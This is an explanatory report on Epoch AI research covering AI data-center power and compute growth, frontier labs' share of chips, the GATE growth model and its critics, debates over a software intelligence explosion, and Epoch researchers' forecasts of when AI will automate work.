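Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the record for computing power has doubled every seven months because chips have also become more energy-efficient. Both rates are fast by recent standards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading systems doubled every nine months.

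Known construction plans fall short of the power trend. Extending the trend from Colossus 2's 1.25 GW gives about 4 GW in the second quarter of 2028. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the largest site planned for that date is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, with 2.3 GW. Epoch lists only sites where construction has begun, so a company that builds as quickly as xAI could still have a 4 GW site by then. Developers can also spread training over several sites. But the Wisconsin site is late, since Epoch had expected it to be complete by September 2027.

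Demand for power may rise much further. A joint report by Epoch and EPRI, an electricity research institute, forecast that training one leading model could take more than 4 GW by 2030. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reported that US AI capacity could grow from around 5 GW to over 50 GW by 2030. For comparison, the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026, most of them American, had 19.6 GW of facility power. Companies have avoided some of the wait for grid connections by installing gas turbines, but at Prometheus and Hyperion the schedule depends on the turbines.

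Local politics adds to the delays. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* reports that Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, banned further data centers, and that a site in Michigan met opposition. OpenAI also dropped a planned expansion at Abilene. This may not reduce the world's computing power, since Epoch's June data show an Abilene expansion going ahead with Microsoft as its user.

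Money looks like a less immediate limit. A gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion to build and equip, two-thirds of it for servers and networking. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, raise money or draw on savings. However, Campbell Hutcheson concluded in an August case study of Anthropic for Epoch that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for frontier companies. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

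Hutcheson's conclusion is about one unusually fast-growing company, and it would not hold if revenue stalled. If spending on chips stayed flat, the computing power sold each year would still grow, but by about 1.49× rather than 2.5×.

### The leading labs' share

Frontier labs' computing power can grow faster than the world's chip supply as long as others use most of the chips. Josh You estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta also have many chips, but they use a large share of them to serve cloud customers and to recommend posts, videos and ads.

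In September 2026, Epoch published estimates for each lab in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Lab | Computing power used, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
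| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The total is 6.1 million H100e, which is 38% of the world's operating chips if installation takes one quarter and 51% if it takes two. You's judgement that the five probably had less than half therefore depends partly on how quickly chips go into service.

OpenAI's figure is more reliable than most because the company disclosed the power capacity of its data centers. That capacity roughly tripled each year: it was 0.2 GW when 2023 ended, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Chips also became more efficient, so computing power grew about 17-fold over the two years.

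Labs can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world's total grows indefinitely. You gives an example in which two labs start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow it 4× a year while the world's total grows 3×. Their share rises by a third each year, doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5× a year, as current chip sales imply, the same labs would need all of it after about three and a half years, which is mid-2029 if they start at the end of 2025.

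After that, growing 4× a year would require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year. Josh You expects that spending to be around $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks it could grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up the economy. He doesn't predict that progress would otherwise stop, since labs would still have a growing stock of chips, better chip designs and new ideas to try.

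### More work from each chip

Slower growth in raw computing power would not slow the use of AI by the same amount, because the cost of a given level of performance is falling much faster than the cost of chips. Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Its earlier estimates ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score. Better chips explain only a factor of about 1.5, which leaves a factor of nearly 9 for smaller models, better software and lower profit margins. These falling costs help people who want last year's performance for less money more than they help a company trying to train the best model in the world.

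H100e also doesn't count improvements in memory and in the links between chips. These matter for AI agents because agents keep rereading what they have already seen and done. Jason Li used the Inference Performance Index, which includes both, and found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6×. These figures cover only one year, and the gap would be smaller in a year when memory improved less.

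Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, in work that Bogaart and colleagues summarized in June 2026, before the new index came out. Consistent with this, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

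## What would automation do to growth, and when do Epoch's researchers expect it?

GATE, a simulation Epoch released in March 2025, is its most detailed attempt to work out what AI would do to the whole economy. Much of Epoch's later writing on growth interprets GATE or covers what it leaves out. *GATE* (2025) models a loop of investment, automation and growth centred on effective compute, which is computing work adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do and how many AI workers can do them.

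In the model, an imaginary planner divides each year's output among consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings, to maximize the value people get from consumption over time. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how AI will develop.

### How GATE turns investment into output

Hardware and software improve according to the same rule:

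growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is, λ sets how much extra spending helps, and φ sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. By default λ is 0.14, so doubling the spending speeds up progress by only 10%. This value is based largely on the history of the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data. Each doubling of software efficiency slows further software progress by about 20%, while the equivalent figure for hardware is about 5%. Progress in either also slows as it approaches an assumed ceiling. Better software immediately improves every chip in use, but better hardware helps only with chips bought afterwards.

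The planner splits effective compute between training and inference. More training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and more inference supplies more AI workers. Within limits, inference can also make up for a lack of training:

capability = training compute × (inference multiplier)^(1/m)

With the default m of 2, using 100 times as much inference compute improves a model's capability as much as using ten times as much training compute. Inference compute can be multiplied by at most 100,000, which is equivalent to about 300 times as much training compute, and any further improvement requires a larger training run.

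In GATE, AI starts with 10% of tasks and can do all of them once capability reaches 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure based on Ajeya Cotra's comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Each tenfold increase in capability adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. With the maximum inference multiplier, a training run of 10^34 effective FLOP would be enough for full automation. That is 200 million times the largest run that GATE assumes for the start of 2025. If training compute kept growing 5× a year and algorithms kept improving 3× a year, reaching it would take about seven years. But the model's range for full automation runs from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, so it could take as little as four years or more than ten. Growth in training compute may also slow well before then.

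The last step combines the tasks into a total:

labour input = (average over all tasks of (work done on the task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter ρ is −0.65 by default. A negative value means that more of one kind of work can't fully make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks AI can't do limit total output. Economists call this a Baumol effect. If AI did unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and everyone moved to the other 70%, labour input would rise only 2.5-fold, and output would rise 1.8-fold until the capital stock caught up. With 90% of tasks automated, labour input would rise about 345-fold. Fast growth before full automation therefore depends on AI continually taking over new tasks.

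Epoch got −0.65 by converting the two ends of a published range of elasticities, 0.45 and 0.87, to values of ρ and averaging them, though the average is closer to −0.69. Those elasticities describe the economy as a whole and may not apply to individual tasks.

### Growth of 23% and investment of $25 trillion

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with GATE's default settings, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, requires AI that can do 50% to 70% of tasks. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, but in the default run it grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on GATE, call that figure extremely unlikely.

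The planner would have put $25 trillion into AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output. That is about 125 times the roughly $200 billion that GATE estimates was actually spent on AI computing in 2024. The $1 trillion of capital spending that Josh You expects in 2027 is 4% of the planner's figure.

The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI would capture much of that under full automation. Reaching full automation six months sooner could therefore be worth up to $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also concede that investors may know about something important that GATE leaves out, which seems at least as likely. If the model gets the first year's spending wrong by a factor of 100, its date for automation is probably too early as well. This error would have less effect on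 the link between the share of tasks automated and growth, but still some, because growth depends on how fast that share rises.

Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions to make the model more realistic:

- AI developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, so the planner acts as if research were a tenth as effective as it is.
- Investors see a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
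- Workers can't move to another task when AI takes over theirs.

With all three frictions included, growth at 40% automation is 12% a year, similar to the fastest growth in East Asia in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive, but only around full automation. The frictions do much less to resolve the investment puzzle. The research friction alone barely changes the planner's spending in 2025. Adding the investors' doubts cuts that spending from 24% of world output to about 15%, still about 80 times what companies spent in 2024.

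### Objections from both sides

In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. The 23% is an average across the whole economy, including housing, cleaning and mining by hand, and they saw no way for AI to transform all of these in two years. They also objected to the single value of ρ, which makes trimming hedges and driving a bus as easy to substitute for each other as any other two tasks. Benzell, who had commented on a draft of the model, thought its curve from computing power to automation had little justification. He also couldn't tell where the starting figure of 10% came from, though the paper's appendix explains that it was worked out backwards from the share of world output spent on computing.

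The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, was more positive. He recommended publication and praised the way the model separates hardware from software progress. His main worry was that the model keeps ρ fixed. AI that now does routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of the model's results might not hold if that happened. He also pointed out that AI research can cause harm that developers don't pay for, so the investment the planner chooses could be too high for society.

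GATE also assumes that software can do physical work without robots. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, attributes some of the model's unrealistic results to this assumption, including the enormous initial investment. Critics add that businesses take time to adopt new technology, and that AI companies with market power might supply less AI labour than the model's planner would.

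Other critics think GATE's predictions are too conservative. The model leaves out productivity growth outside AI, so AI never speeds up research in medicine or materials. It also has no realistic way for AI to improve its own software rapidly while the rest of the economy grows at its usual pace. In the model, software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by roughly 1,000% that year.

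Potlogea and Ho reply that they tried to build in the sceptics' objections and still got large accelerations. They add that including more bottlenecks would raise the question of whether they were forcing the model to give a particular answer. They think anyone who puts the chance of explosive growth this century below 1% or above 99% is overconfident. GATE supports this modest conclusion reasonably well. The model has critics on both sides, but its errors may not cancel out. It leaves out both robots and faster research, and nobody can tell whether one omission matters far more than the other without modelling both.

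### Can AI research speed itself up?

Researchers now debate the missing software feedback separately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

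Whether it would do so depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the research input multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, twice as many AI researchers make software more than twice as efficient, so the same chips can run more than twice as many researchers and progress keeps accelerating. If r is below 1, progress gradually slows.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. Counting research papers gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with wide uncertainty. Their other method used OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic terms, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. Weighting compute at two-thirds, its rough share of research spending, gives

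r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

An r of 1.1 is just below the threshold, but it is based on an estimate that software progress is threefold a year. The sixfold estimate from the paper behind the ECI would raise r to about 1.6, which is above the threshold.

Both figures assume that compute for experiments grows along with the number of researchers. It wouldn't in a purely software-driven explosion, and Ho and Whitfill show that r would then fall by a factor of three, to about 0.3 or 0.5. On those numbers, a shortage of compute would stop the explosion even if the more optimistic estimate of software progress is right.

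That result depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula like the one that combines tasks in GATE. With a substitution parameter of −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers on today's chips would speed up software progress about 30-fold, fitting a decade of progress into four months. If researchers and compute have equal weight and the parameter is −0.65, as in GATE, the speed-up is only about threefold. No good estimate of this parameter exists for AI research.

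*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but only greater capability lets AI do a larger share of the research. If efficiency alone improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. The ceiling on research capacity has the same form as GATE's ceiling on labour input. With GATE's substitution parameter, even unlimited AI labour on 30% of research tasks would raise capacity only 2.5-fold.

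### A limit on working in parallel

Phil Trammell (2026), Epoch's head of economics, identifies another limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Extra researchers therefore help only if the work can be divided into different tasks and the results combined, which requires what Trammell calls parallelization technology. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology. If today's parallelization technology let 10,000 AI researchers work usefully at once, another million would add nothing until it improved.

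Standard models have no such ceiling. Ho and Whitfill had noted that, with enough researchers, these models give almost unlimited progress within minutes. In reality, some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and extra chips can't shorten that wait, although faster ones can. AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from one another's results. Copies of the same model can share code and notes more easily than people can, so Trammell expects automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination, but he doubts this would remove the ceiling.

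Where research would otherwise accelerate without limit, he describes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The ceiling doesn't matter and the explosion goes ahead.
- It improves more slowly than the supply of research effort but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

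Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter constraint until now, so past growth rates can't show which case applies. He doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. He also lists ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers, such as better judgement about which experiments to run. His argument therefore weakens forecasts based on the number of AI researchers more than forecasts based on their intelligence.

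Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train faster. Researchers could see how many agents it takes before they start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Fixing the time helps to separate the effect of this duplication from the growing difficulty of a problem as people make progress on it.

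Ho and Whitfill called for experiments in November 2025, mainly about compute and data. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers, and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also wanted to know how much apparent software progress comes from better data, because a software explosion would be less likely if much of it does. Small experiments are affordable, but their results may not carry over to frontier models, and experiments at frontier scale need a frontier company's budget.

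### Tracking the automation of AI research

It would also help to know how much AI research AI already does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026 by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, lists over 60 tasks involved in that research. The name refers to O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US occupations whose task descriptions are too vague for this purpose. Epoch's list has six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, "Run", includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of chips working and keeping public services stable.

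Each task has a rating from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 4, it completes most of the task under supervision, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Repeated ratings could show automation spreading from one part of research to another, which a benchmark average can't.

The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. Denain, Kwon and Ho also note that nobody knows which tasks AI must take over before research accelerates sharply. Some tasks may disappear, since AI systems doing research might not need to write one another memos. A simple average of the ratings could therefore be misleading. Surveys of researchers at AI companies, or logs of how they use AI, would make the ratings more reliable.

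### When Epoch's researchers expect automation

In February 2026, AI agents failed three test tasks that Ho had taken from his own work. He estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter when they would do each one well enough for him to use the results.

| Task | Chance by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild GATE's interactive website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
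| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho thought AI would do large parts of his current work between 2027 and 2029, but he didn't expect to lose his job by 2029. The parts he had picked weren't the hardest, and he expected to move on to whatever AI still did badly. If AI could write good podcast questions, for instance, he would still have to ask the follow-ups. He thought the job itself would last a few years longer.

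He seems to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at long software tasks. He expected it to manage tasks about a day long by the end of 2026, and thought the website would take a person several days. Claude Fable 5.2's ECI score suggests a time horizon of about two working weeks. But in Epoch's November trial, the best models still fell short of its standard for employees.

In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, from September 2025, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman thought economic growth could reach 10% a year by 2035. They joked that economists would call this insanely high and AI researchers would call it insanely low. They expected AI to be able to write all code by 2030, though they disagreed about whether people would still review it. They also expected AI to have done most of the work of solving a famous problem in maths or physics by then. One of them said it wouldn't be very surprising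 if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis within five years, and an AI-assisted proof came 14 months later, in November 2026. The growth forecast is much harder to judge this early. They said their method of extending trends breaks down by 2040.

In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast released a week after GATE, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated when US growth would exceed 5% a year. Both had co-written GATE and have since left Epoch. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives Barnett's median as 2035 to 2040 and Erdil's as 2055 to 2060. Erdil had started the GATE project, yet he expected 5% growth in the United States to take about 30 years, while the model shows 23% world growth in 2027. He doubted that AI would soon master common sense and routine physical work. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation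 of remote work and noted that many others at Epoch expected it much sooner.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, expects much faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Nine months earlier, Ho thought AI would probably still be unable to post his articles online by then.
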